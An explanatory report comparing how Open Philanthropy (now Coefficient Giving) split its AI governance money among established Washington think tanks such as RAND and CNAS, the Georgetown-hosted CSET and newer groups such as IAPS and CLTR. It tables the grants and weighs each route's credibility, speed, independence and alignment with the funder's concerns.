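# Open Philanthropy's choice between funding established Washington think tanks and founding new AI governance organizations

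## What was Open Philanthropy choosing between?

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of its grants pay people to advise governments. Some of these people work at think tanks much older than the concern about AI, such as the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Others work at groups only a few years old, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Open Philanthropy seems never to have published a comparison of the two kinds of organization, so readers have to infer its reasoning from essays, grant pages and the grants themselves.

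### The funder and its donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, though the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to the introduction to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff find, investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays for them.

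The word "recommend" makes the two sound more separate than they are. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of the board that governs the grantmakers' employer. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page described the couple as funding most of its grantmaking and running costs. The grants may still be paid in another organization's name. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions* lists among the usual payers the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which hold donor-advised funds (accounts from which a charity makes gifts on a donor's advice). Someone who searches a think tank's donor list for "Open Philanthropy" can therefore miss the grant.

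Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the new name as part of a plan to advise many donors, and turned its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths therefore still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

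Luke Muehlhauser ran the team that made the AI policy grants for most of the relevant period. He joined in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where he was executive director. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will shape how the development and use of AI affect society. His team cares mainly about the part that bears on "transformative AI", by which he means software that changes the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

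In July 2026 Caleb Watney took over the American half of the job, and Muehlhauser's team became "AI Governance & International Policy". Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy backed early on (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He now oversees grants to Washington think tanks after running a young one himself.

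Open Philanthropy's stated reason for funding institutions rather than a campaign for a particular law is what Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty". For many policies, his team could not tell whether success would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. In his toy example, a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 40 units on average. If half of that 40% is instead a chance of equal harm, the average drops to zero. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say Open Philanthropy put its early AI money into academic research, training, and institutions that would look into possible policies because of the same uncertainty.

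### What a Washington think tank does

A think tank employs researchers to study public policy and tries to get their findings to policymakers. The researchers write reports and brief congressional staff and officials, often in private. They also host meetings where people from different agencies and both parties can talk. Some researchers go into government, temporarily or permanently.

Officials put up with all this because think tanks are useful to them. *Think Tanks and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Haass 2002) lists five benefits, including new thinking, experts who can serve in the administration and Congress, and a venue for building shared understanding of the options. Haass was then in charge of policy planning at the State Department and wrote as a user of think tanks' work, so his account is good evidence of why officials listen to them but weaker evidence of whether their advice is good.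 The Wilson Center, a Washington institution that Open Philanthropy funded, ran AI policy seminars for congressional staff, executive-branch staff and some members of Congress.

Muehlhauser's model of success comes from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on controlling Soviet nuclear weapons. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where they briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

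It is a wonderful story for a funder: report, briefing, law. But one of Muehlhauser's own footnotes complicates it. There Carter and his co-author William Perry recall that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The foundations may have sped up or improved a law that was coming anyway, which is still worth a lot, but it is a smaller claim than having caused it. (Muehlhauser offers the case only as proof that governance of a technology can matter enormously, and says that he draws no parallel between nuclear and AI risks.)

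Think tanks get their money from government contracts, foundations, individuals, companies and foreign governments. Good figures are scarce. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* reports that the leading foreign policy think tanks received $1.5 billion from the U.S. government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors. The accompanying brief, *Big Ideas and Big Money*, covers 50 think tanks over five years and rates only nine as fully transparent. The database behind both tracks only those three sources, so it cannot show how much any think tank receives from a foundation like Good Ventures.

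### Three routes into the policy debate

The first option is a grant to an established institution, such as RAND, CNAS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) or the Federation of American Scientists. These institutions already had reputations, staff and other funders before the AI money arrived, and the grant adds a subject to their existing work.

A hosted centre is a new unit, with its own leader and budget, inside an older institution. Open Philanthropy's main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The centre is meant to benefit from the host's reputation while its leader decides what to study.

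A new organization has its own leadership and no older host institution to support it. IAPS is the American example. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in London, is another new organization, but it serves here only as a comparison because it works on the British government, and any success there is weak evidence of what a similar group could do in Congress.

"Founding" is a loose word for this last route. At one extreme, the funder has the idea, recruits the leader and provides the money. The Center for Global Development, which studies how rich countries' policies affect the world's poor, began this way. Open Philanthropy credits the philanthropist Ed Scott with the original concept and with recruiting Nancy Birdsall to lead it. At the other extreme, the funder gives early money to founders who had already decided to start an organization. Watney's institute looks closer to the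 second.

Open Philanthropy was at first wary of starting organizations. In his 2015 essay *Funder-Initiated Startups*, co-founder Karnofsky noted with surprise how many prominent nonprofits had begun with a funder. He skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major think tanks and judged that a funder had played a major role in starting five: Brookings, Cato, Demos, Heritage and Roosevelt. This is thin evidence. He calls it nothing like a comprehensive list, and it includes only think tanks that survived, because those that donors start and soon close rarely get Wikipedia pages.

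His guesses at an explanation are more plausible. A founder cannot fund a nonprofit from early sales, and philanthropists want such different things that people with ideas may not bother to write a proposal until they know a funder is interested. Even so, Karnofsky concluded that funders should treat creating an organization as "something of a last resort", since it takes far more work than supporting an existing one.

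In 2026, Berger's letter described a tension between giving more to existing grantees and creating new organizations that could absorb large sums later. Both compete for the time of the same few grantmakers. He wrote that new organizations take much more labour per dollar at first but can bring greater benefits later. That September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* went further, stating that grantmakers' job includes helping to create organizations that ought to exist but don't. The post also launched *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders of AI safety initiatives.

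Neither statement is specifically about Washington think tanks. Watney more or less addressed them when he took the job, saying that AI would demand capable institutions, "many of which don’t exist yet".

Open Philanthropy never had to choose only one route, because a funder with billions can pay for both RAND and IAPS in the same year. But as Berger's remark about time shows, it cannot give every project a grantmaker's full attention. One large grant to an established institution probably takes less attention per dollar than finding a founder does. If so, part of the appeal of the established route came from Open Philanthropy's limited staff time rather than from the think tanks themselves.

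### Four kinds of grant

The terms of a grant settle how much say the funder keeps, perhaps more than the choice of recipient does.

General support leaves the funder with the least influence. The recipient may spend the money on anything within its mission, and the funder has no further say until the grant is up for renewal. Open Philanthropy's forerunner at GiveWell was already working this way when Karnofsky (2013), in *Grant to Center for Global Development (CGD)*, announced a gift from Good Ventures for the think tank's general operations.

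A discretionary gift goes to an institution for its chief executive to allocate, as Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND did. The funder gives up control over individual projects and relies on the chief executive's judgement, or on a successor's if that person leaves.

A project grant ties the money to a named piece of work, person or programme. Muehlhauser mentions funding two 2020 publications on how to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems. The funder picks the topic in advance but should not pick the conclusion. The funder may have less control than the grant's terms suggest, because an institution that already meant to do the work can shift its own money elsewhere. The grant then in effect funds that other spending, which the funder never saw.

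Planning grants are small and pay an institution to find out whether a larger project is worth doing. The funder commits only to this exploration, so it can still decide whether to fund the larger project.

More control is not obviously better. Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A think tank treated this way would be a poor source of advice, even for the funder.

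### Four criteria

Comparing the routes requires four criteria for success, each defined so that evidence could show that a route fails to meet it.

An organization has *credibility* if officials will meet with it or cite its work. Evidence for it includes invitations to testify and citations in bills or agency documents. A reputation among other researchers does not count unless officials share it. It is doubtful that credibility in Washington requires openness about funding, though a statement in Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) calls it a minimum requirement. By the institute's count, about 40% of the top 75 foreign policy think tanks disclose no donors, so secrecy has evidently not kept them from becoming leading institutions. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that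 only 35% of the North American think tanks in its survey disclose their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia.

*Speed* is the time from grant to usable advice. It excludes the funder's own approval process, because a quick approval doesn't help an official if the grantee then spends a year hiring. Approval has become much quicker. In 2026, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a first grant for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

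*Independence* requires that an organization could survive losing the funder and that outsiders believe it is independent. One can estimate the first from the dependence ratio, which is the funder's yearly grants divided by the recipient's yearly revenue. The second depends partly on the donors' other interests, so even a think tank with a healthy budget can fail to meet it because of who its donors are. Moskovitz, for example, invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India in *Change agents*.

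*Alignment* here means that the work addresses the risks the funder cares about. AI researchers use the same word for a different thing, making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Berger and Oehlsen list the risks: extreme misuse, such as AI-designed bioweapons or tools for authoritarian control; loss of control over advanced AI agents; and change so rapid that institutions buckle and security crises follow. An excellent report on AI in hiring decisions would not meet this criterion. The staff's motives don't matter, since Muehlhauser says he will fund useful work whether or not the grantee has any interest in transformative AI.

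These criteria can conflict, and Berger and Oehlsen describe a case that shows how, though they don't present it that way. One group that Open Philanthropy had funded found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. RAND, which it had also funded, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two papers looked at somewhat different conditions, but their findings support opposite views of the risk. RAND's paper passes the alignment test, because it is about the right risk. It is also the kind of evidence a sceptical official would want before believing that funders could not buy RAND's conclusions. Yet it weakens the case for safeguards against one of the dangers that worry Open Philanthropy most. A funder that required grantees to agree with it about the size of the risk, and not just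 to study it, would get fewer papers like RAND's, and officials would have less reason to trust the ones it did get.

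## Where did the money go?

Most of the money went to CSET, the centre Open Philanthropy launched inside Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy recommended about $102 million for CSET from 2019 to 2021, or 57% of the roughly $178 million total for the six organizations counted here. RAND, CNAS and CSIS together received about $56 million, nearly all of it since July 2022. The young organizations IAPS and CLTR together received about $20 million, all of it since January 2024.

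The table lists the grants behind these sums. The figures come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, except the figure for the September 2025 gift to RAND. That figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, an aggregator's copy of the funder's entry.

| Route | Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted centre | CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of the centre |
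| Hosted centre | CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| Hosted centre | CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Established | CNAS | Before July 2022 | $116,744 | Not stated | Project grant |
| Established | CSIS | September 2020 | $118,307 | Not stated | Planning grant |
| Established | CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | 3 years | Project grant |
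| Established | RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
| Established | RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
| Established | RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
| Established | RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
| Established | RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
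| Established | RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Discretionary gift |
| Established | CNAS | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | 3 years | Project grant |
| Established | RAND | September 2025 | $10,000,000 | 3 years | Project grant |
| New | IAPS | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Not stated | General support |
| New | IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Not stated | General support |
| New | CLTR | August 2024 | $5,119,246 (£4 million) | 3 years | General support, plus a match of up to £3 million |
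| New | IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | General support |

Read by date, the table looks less like one choice among three routes than a succession of them. CSET's money came first, the large grants to established institutions began a year after its last award, and IAPS and CLTR came last. (Open Philanthropy was funding other young groups earlier, so the order holds only for these recipients.)

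Throughout, Open Philanthropy mostly chose whom to fund and let the recipients decide how to spend the money. Only about $24 million of the $178 million, or 13%, paid for a named project or a planning exercise.

### CSET

The first grant to CSET was worth $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes it as large compared with the funder's earlier grants, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. CSET received another $8 million two years later, which Good Ventures says was meant to add to the original support. The third grant, of $38.9 million, is larger than the combined total for IAPS and CLTR in the table.

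CSET put that last increase at $42 million and its total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The total passes $100 million despite the roughly $3 million difference, and averages nearly $15 million a year over those seven calendar years.

Georgetown also received two grants, of $246,564 and $239,061, for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* attributes the fellowship to the university and does not mention CSET, so the total excludes them.

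### RAND, CNAS and some smaller sums

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $42 million in under three years. The first $32 million came as six gifts that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. The largest was $10.5 million, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

The seventh gift is more like a project grant because it supports Canary, an effort to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had already announced about $38 million for Canary through a funding collaborative. About $17 million of that was for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and is RAND's partner in Canary, which leaves about $21 million for the rest of the project. Open Philanthropy's $10 million could be part of that $21 million or an addition to it. If it is part of it, adding the two announcements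 together would count the $10 million twice.

Open Philanthropy's first grants to CNAS were small. It paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report on technological risk by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and says it gave a further $116,744 to support Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security. The July 2022 grant was more than forty times that amount, and Good Ventures lists the next grant at $8.3 million, also over three years.

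The only entry for CSIS is the planning grant. Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* describes the grant's purpose as exploring possible projects on accidents in a technological race. If a larger project followed, the total for established institutions is too low.

Some smaller grants are also missing from the total. The Wilson Center's seminars, described earlier, would count as support for an established institution. The $423,500 that went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in July 2024 probably would too. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* calls this an exit grant, the funder's term for a last grant that gives a recipient time to find other funding. Adding the $423,500 would raise the established total by less than 1%.

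Open Philanthropy appears to have published no AI grant to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation received $1.5 million in 2024 for an 18-month project on AI and global risk, but the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a separate organization, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The federation seems to have taken up AI without AI funding from Open Philanthropy.

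### IAPS and CLTR

Funding for IAPS grew quickly. It received two grants totaling $3.8 million in early 2024, and then Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* recorded $11.5 million over two years. That is more than any single gift to RAND in the table. It is also about twice the annual amount CNAS receives under its current grant, although CNAS is far older and better known.

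IAPS probably received somewhat more than this. In January 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, got $2.1 million for five research programmes and IAPS, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. An even six-way split would give IAPS $350,000, but the published description does not break down the total.

The $5.1 million grant to CLTR, by contrast, is an upper limit on what went to AI, because some of it may have funded other work. The institute works on extreme risks generally, and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* lists the grant under both biosecurity and AI. Open Philanthropy also promised to match what CLTR raised elsewhere, pound for pound, up to £3 million, which Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* converts to about $4 million. The total excludes the match because CLTR had to find other donors to get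 it.

The table could include other young groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy describes as an advocacy organization, received $3 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* records two grants totalling $3 million for GovAI, which researches AI governance and helps build the field. Neither is a Washington think tank in the sense used here. Including both would raise the total for new organizations to about $26 million, still less than half of what the established institutions received.

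The Institute for Progress is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving says it was one of the institute's early supporters, but the institute also works on immigration and on how science is organized, so a grant to it is only partly for AI policy.

### Did support grow in 2025?

Comparing totals favours the recipients that Open Philanthropy has funded longest. Yearly rates are fairer, but they require some assumptions where Open Philanthropy did not publish a grant's length.

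| Recipient | Total | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101.9 million | $14.6 million over 2019–2025 |
| RAND | $42.0 million | $10.7 million in discretionary gifts over 2023–2025, plus $3.3 million for Canary from September 2025 |
| CNAS | $13.6 million | $1.7 million from July 2022; $2.8 million from June 2025 |
| IAPS | $15.4 million | $3.1 million from January 2024; $5.8 million from April 2025 |
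| CLTR | $5.1 million | $1.7 million from August 2024, or up to $3.0 million with the full match |

(The first IAPS rate assumes that the two grants of early 2024 lasted until the next one arrived, 15 months after January.)

By this measure, support for CNAS rose by about 62% in 2025, and support for IAPS nearly doubled. Both increases came when Open Philanthropy renewed its funding, so it was expanding its support for an established think tank and a young organization within months of each other.

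Discretionary gifts to RAND fell from $16 million in 2023 to $13.5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2025. Counting the whole $10 million Canary gift in 2025, the year it was awarded, raises that year's total to $12.5 million, but RAND has three years to spend the gift. RAND may also have been spending its 2024 gifts well into 2025, since no spending period was published for any of them.

Whether support for established institutions grew in 2025 depends on how the grants are counted. Their awards totaled $13.5 million in 2024 and $20.8 million in 2025, a rise of just over half. But dividing each grant by its length, and treating RAND's discretionary gifts as lasting one year, gives a fall from about $15 million to under $9 million. Support for new organizations clearly grew, since both methods show an increase for IAPS and CLTR together. Support for CNAS also grew, but the figures don't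 clearly show growth for established institutions as a whole.

### A small part of the AI budget

Coefficient Giving has not published a total for its AI giving in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates it at about $400 million across 226 public grants. The 2025 awards to RAND, CNAS and IAPS add up to $32 million, or roughly 8% of that estimate.

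Much of the growth went to technical AI safety, meaning research on making the systems themselves safe. Berger's letter reports that Coefficient Giving raised its grants in this area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That $111 million increase is more than CSET has received in total. The think tank awards in the table were worth about half as much as the technical grants in 2024 and about a fifth as much in 2025.

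The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $1 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025. Berger was more cautious in March 2026, writing that time spent on starting new organizations might keep AI giving from increasing dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving's call in September to scale its AI work urgently makes a large increase more likely, but the $1 billion figure comes from one outsider, and the bulletin warns that its numbers are often best guesses.

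Even the 2025 estimate is shaky. Berger counts more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If each had its own entry on the public list, fewer than 26 of the 226 entries would be left for governance, training and everything else, and they would average over $9 million each, which is hard to believe. Either many grants are missing from the list, in which case the true total is above $400 million, or single entries often cover several grants, as GovAI's does. The estimate also includes an entire fund for catastrophic risks, and some of that fund's grants may have nothing to do with AI.

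### How far to trust the totals

Published grant amounts change, so two careful people can arrive at different totals. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives the 2022 grant as $4,816,710, whereas Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives $5,149,398 and dates the revision to April 2024. The first IAPS grant also rose, from $2,916,898 to $3,011,895. These revisions, of 7% and 3%, are too small to affect any comparison between routes.

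Dates are even less reliable. Open Philanthropy dated CLTR's grant to August 2024, and CLTR announced it on 10 October, as Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* records. A two-month lag doesn't matter when counting grants from 2019, but it could hide much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in 2026. References to previous grants don't fill the gaps either. For example, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes a gift that "follows" the one of July 2024, but omits the $6 million that came in between.

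Coefficient Giving's published grants don't include all the money it directs. It leaves some grants out, and it also advises donors who pay grantees themselves. According to its call for AI governance proposals, as reposted by Granted AI, funding might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. A think tank could therefore get much of its budget through Coefficient Giving's advice but little from Good Ventures. This gap probably matters more for recent grants than for CSET's, because Coefficient Giving's work with other donors has grown so much since then.

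None of this changes CSET's place at the top of the table. No other recipient would overtake it unless the public record were missing about $60 million for RAND.

CSET's $102 million is harder to classify. Good Ventures calls CSET a new think tank that Open Philanthropy "incubated". By that description, the money belongs with the grants to IAPS and CLTR, and 69% of the $178 million went to new organizations. But the CSET grants went to Georgetown, a university far older than any think tank in the table. If that makes them support for an established institution, the established share is 89%. One can use the same grants to argue that Open Philanthropy prefers new organizations or that it prefers established ones, which is the main reason for treating the hosted centre as a separate route.

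Sorting the grants by leader shows another pattern. Matheny was CSET's first director and still ran it when the January 2021 grant was made. The $63 million CSET had received by then and the $32 million he later had at his discretion at RAND total $95 million, more than half of all the money in the table. When Open Philanthropy announced the first RAND gift, it praised his earlier work in the intelligence community, at CSET and in the White House before saying that RAND was well placed to use the money. This is only one person's career, and he may have been offered those jobs for the same qualities that impressed the funder. Still, a good part of what looks like a preference for one kind of institution may have been confidence in Matheny.

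## What does a grant to an established think tank buy?

If Open Philanthropy was mostly betting on Jason Matheny, it could have paid him to start his own organization. Instead it funded RAND, which dates from 1948, after he joined. RAND must have added something that a talented person with funding would lack. The usual answer is credibility. Officials who have never heard of a new AI programme have heard of RAND, and they extend some of their trust in RAND to the programme. That is probably right, but credibility covers several separate advantages, and some are more plausible than others.

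### How a new programme borrows a reputation

An official who receives a forty-page report on how spies might steal an AI model can't check the engineering, but can see who published it. A report from a two-year-old group might be excellent, but the official would need time to find that out, whereas they already recognise RAND's name. A new programme at an established think tank benefits from the institution's reputation from its first publication.

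The name works as a shortcut only while the institution refuses to put it on bad work. RAND says that it holds all its research to a "robust quality assurance process". When RAND (2026) named Jim Mitre, a defence policy specialist, as chief research officer in January, it made upholding the standards for quality and independence part of his job. What CNAS shows in public is lighter. In a report of November 2025, CNAS (2025) thanks twelve people for comments on drafts, and at least one of them, Paul Scharre, works there. Comments from colleagues can improve a report a good deal, but they are a weaker check than a reviewer with the power to stop publication. (CNAS may have such reviewers too. An acknowledgements page wouldn't show it.)

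Established think tanks also have contacts in government. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Those that commissioned at least $100,000 of work active in fiscal 2025 include the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, its research agency DARPA, and the Congressional Research Service. RAND also operates four federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government and advise its leaders. A new AI researcher at RAND can therefore ask a colleague who in the Pentagon reads work like theirs, though the client list doesn't prove that the AI researchers benefit from these contracts.

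Some government work requires security clearances, and a think tank can't apply for one on its own. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because there is classified work to do. RAND has done such work for decades, while a young group can hire someone who holds a clearance but may have little classified work for them. This matters for AI because some of the relevant facts, such as what foreign intelligence services are able to steal, are secret. But much of the debate over AI policy is public, and a clearance adds little there.

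An established think tank also gains standing from the former officials on its boards. RAND's trustees include Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Stefanie Tompkins, a former director of DARPA. Chuck Hagel, a former Secretary of Defense, chairs the advisory board of the RAND division that houses its AI centres. Most of that board's other 23 members come from business and investment, so it looks at least as useful for raising money as for gaining access to the Pentagon.

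Then there is the traffic between think tanks and government. Jeff Alstott, who founded RAND's first AI policy centre, has held technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography. CNAS's *Emma Borden* describes a Pentagon official of four years' service who became associate director of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. Such people know how a decision gets made. For a funder, though, the bigger prize is movement in the other direction, where a researcher takes ideas into an agency, and these careers mostly don't show it. (Alstott's partly does: in 2025 he was also running a programme at the National Science Foundation.)

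Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's main AI centre, says in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the centre combines technical knowledge with "credibility with the national security community". He has an interest in saying so, and the behaviour of a younger organization is slightly better evidence. In 2025 RAND and CLTR, the London group, produced a risk index of AI tools for biology. They looked at more than 1,100 tools, studied 57 closely and rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. CLTR had its own biosecurity specialists but still worked with RAND, perhaps for its name or just for the extra staff.

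### What the institution takes in return

An institution normally keeps part of a grant for its buildings, accountants and lawyers. If it adds 40% to the direct cost of a project, a $1 million grant buys about $714,000 of research. The 40% is only an illustration, since Open Philanthropy's grant pages for RAND and CNAS list no overhead rates. A new organization needs an accountant too, so the funder loses only the part of the other $286,000 that exceeds what a small group would pay for the same services.

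The review that earns a think tank's reports trust also adds some delay. Richard Danzig already had a draft of his work on technological risk when Open Philanthropy made its first grant for it in August 2017, and the finished report was out by September 2018. Part of that year went to revisions the grant was meant to fund, so not all of it was delay. Still, AI can change a lot in a year, and it changes much faster now than it did then.

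AI also has to compete with other subjects for a think tank's attention. In its review of 2025, RAND (2025) covered AI alongside air bases in the Pacific, the rebuilding of Gaza, the federal debt, the pay of military reservists and a new way to chart the regions of space around any planet. RAND's president has to attend to more than AI catastrophes, and a successor might give them much less thought. Other donors also have their own priorities. In October 2026 RAND (2026) filled a chair in Taiwan policy with the support of Benny Hu, who had established its Taiwan Initiative.

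A think tank's need to protect its relationships with other clients is harder to observe. The Army asked RAND how best to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines. Suppose a donor-funded team at RAND concluded that the Army should abandon the idea. RAND's managers would have a reason to ask for softer wording or another round of review, because the Army pays for a lot of other research. There is no public evidence that this has happened. RAND says its work is free of bias whoever sponsors it, and its researchers did advise the Army to introduce AI slowly and start with simple tasks. But such pressure would rarely leave evidence, so the absence of any is only mildly reassuring.

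### CNAS: five years of small grants

Open Philanthropy's support for CNAS began with a manuscript by Danzig, the former Navy secretary. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the 2017 grant of $260,000 paid him to revise and publish the draft, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because it broadly agreed with him that the national security community should spend more time on emerging risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience made him a particularly good person to spread that message in the community.

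This is borrowed credibility in its purest form, and most of it was Danzig's. CNAS's name on the cover was perhaps a bonus. (The supply of such people is small. Danzig is also a trustee emeritus of RAND.)

A year later, *Technology Roulette* was finished, and Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* says the report is about managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. The new grant of $400,352 was for taking the report's ideas to more American officials and to national security leaders abroad.

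The next grants funded work on AI by CNAS's own staff, whereas earlier funding had supported Danzig's work on technology in general. One was a $24,350 planning grant for CNAS to explore possible projects on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* dates another, for Scharre's work on AI and security, to October 2020. The planning grant's page is undated, so that grant may have come before or after Scharre's.

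Another $101,187 went to a working group on military AI, with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy wanted the group to look into confidence-building measures, which are steps rival states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. The timing was unlucky, since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about five months into the 18-month grant, which Longterm Wiki dates to September 2021.

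The three-year grant followed in July 2022, and on 17 August CNAS (2022) announced a multi-year project on AI safety and stability. CNAS warned that AI systems could fail in unexpected ways, and that in military competition one nation's actions affect the others. Danzig and the working group had already addressed much of this. CNAS could launch the project within weeks of the award because it already had people and a subject.

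The five AI and technology grants before July 2022 came to about $900,000, less than a fifth of the grant that followed. (Only Scharre's is included in the $178 million total given earlier. The other four would add less than $800,000.) For that money Open Philanthropy could learn whether CNAS completed its projects, whether officials would listen to a speech about accidents, and whether anyone on the staff wanted to lead work on AI. If the results had been bad, it could have stopped after any grant, and CNAS would have continued its work on other subjects. A new centre is harder to test this way because it requires a long first commitment.

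Open Philanthropy may have made each of these grants simply because it looked like a good purchase at the time, not as part of a larger plan. Three people there investigated them: Helen Toner the first, Claire Zabel the second, and Luke Muehlhauser the planning grant and Scharre's. The two for Danzig came from the budget for global catastrophic risks in general. Still, the funder knew CNAS well before it committed millions, whether or not anyone had intended the earlier grants as a test.

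CNAS has replaced "safety" with "security" in the project's name, which is now *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. The change may only reflect the wording Washington prefers, and Britain's AI Safety Institute made the same change in 2025. The project's publications include commentary on AI in nuclear weapons, on authoritarian propaganda, on China's use of AI and on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. A funder who supports CNAS gets work on AI risk from a defence official's point of view. Others have also thought this worth paying for. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a grant of $156,770 to improve how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI.

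### RAND: money for the president

Open Philanthropy also tried a small grant at RAND, giving $30,751 for Andrew Lohn, a researcher there, to explore the state of AI assurance, the methods for establishing that a system will behave as intended. But that grant explains little of what came later. The first discretionary gift was almost 180 times as large and came in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became president. RAND's reputation and clients were the same as before. The obvious difference was Matheny, although ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime and made AI policy look far more urgent.

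Open Philanthropy's published reasons, which concern Matheny's record and RAND's position, explain why it gave him money but not why it let him decide how to spend it. The most likely explanation is the way RAND is funded. Clients usually pay RAND to answer their own questions, and RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for them. With money that isn't tied to a project, RAND's president can set up a team before any agency sees a need for one. He also knows better than a grantmaker in San Francisco which of his researchers are good and which are available.

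Matheny used the first gift to launch a technology policy training programme and a research fund, which Open Philanthropy describes as helping to produce the information policymakers need about emerging technology and security. The April 2024 gift supported the same two initiatives. That August he allocated $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which Alstott founded. In May 2025 he spread a smaller gift across the training programme, the research fund, the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures.

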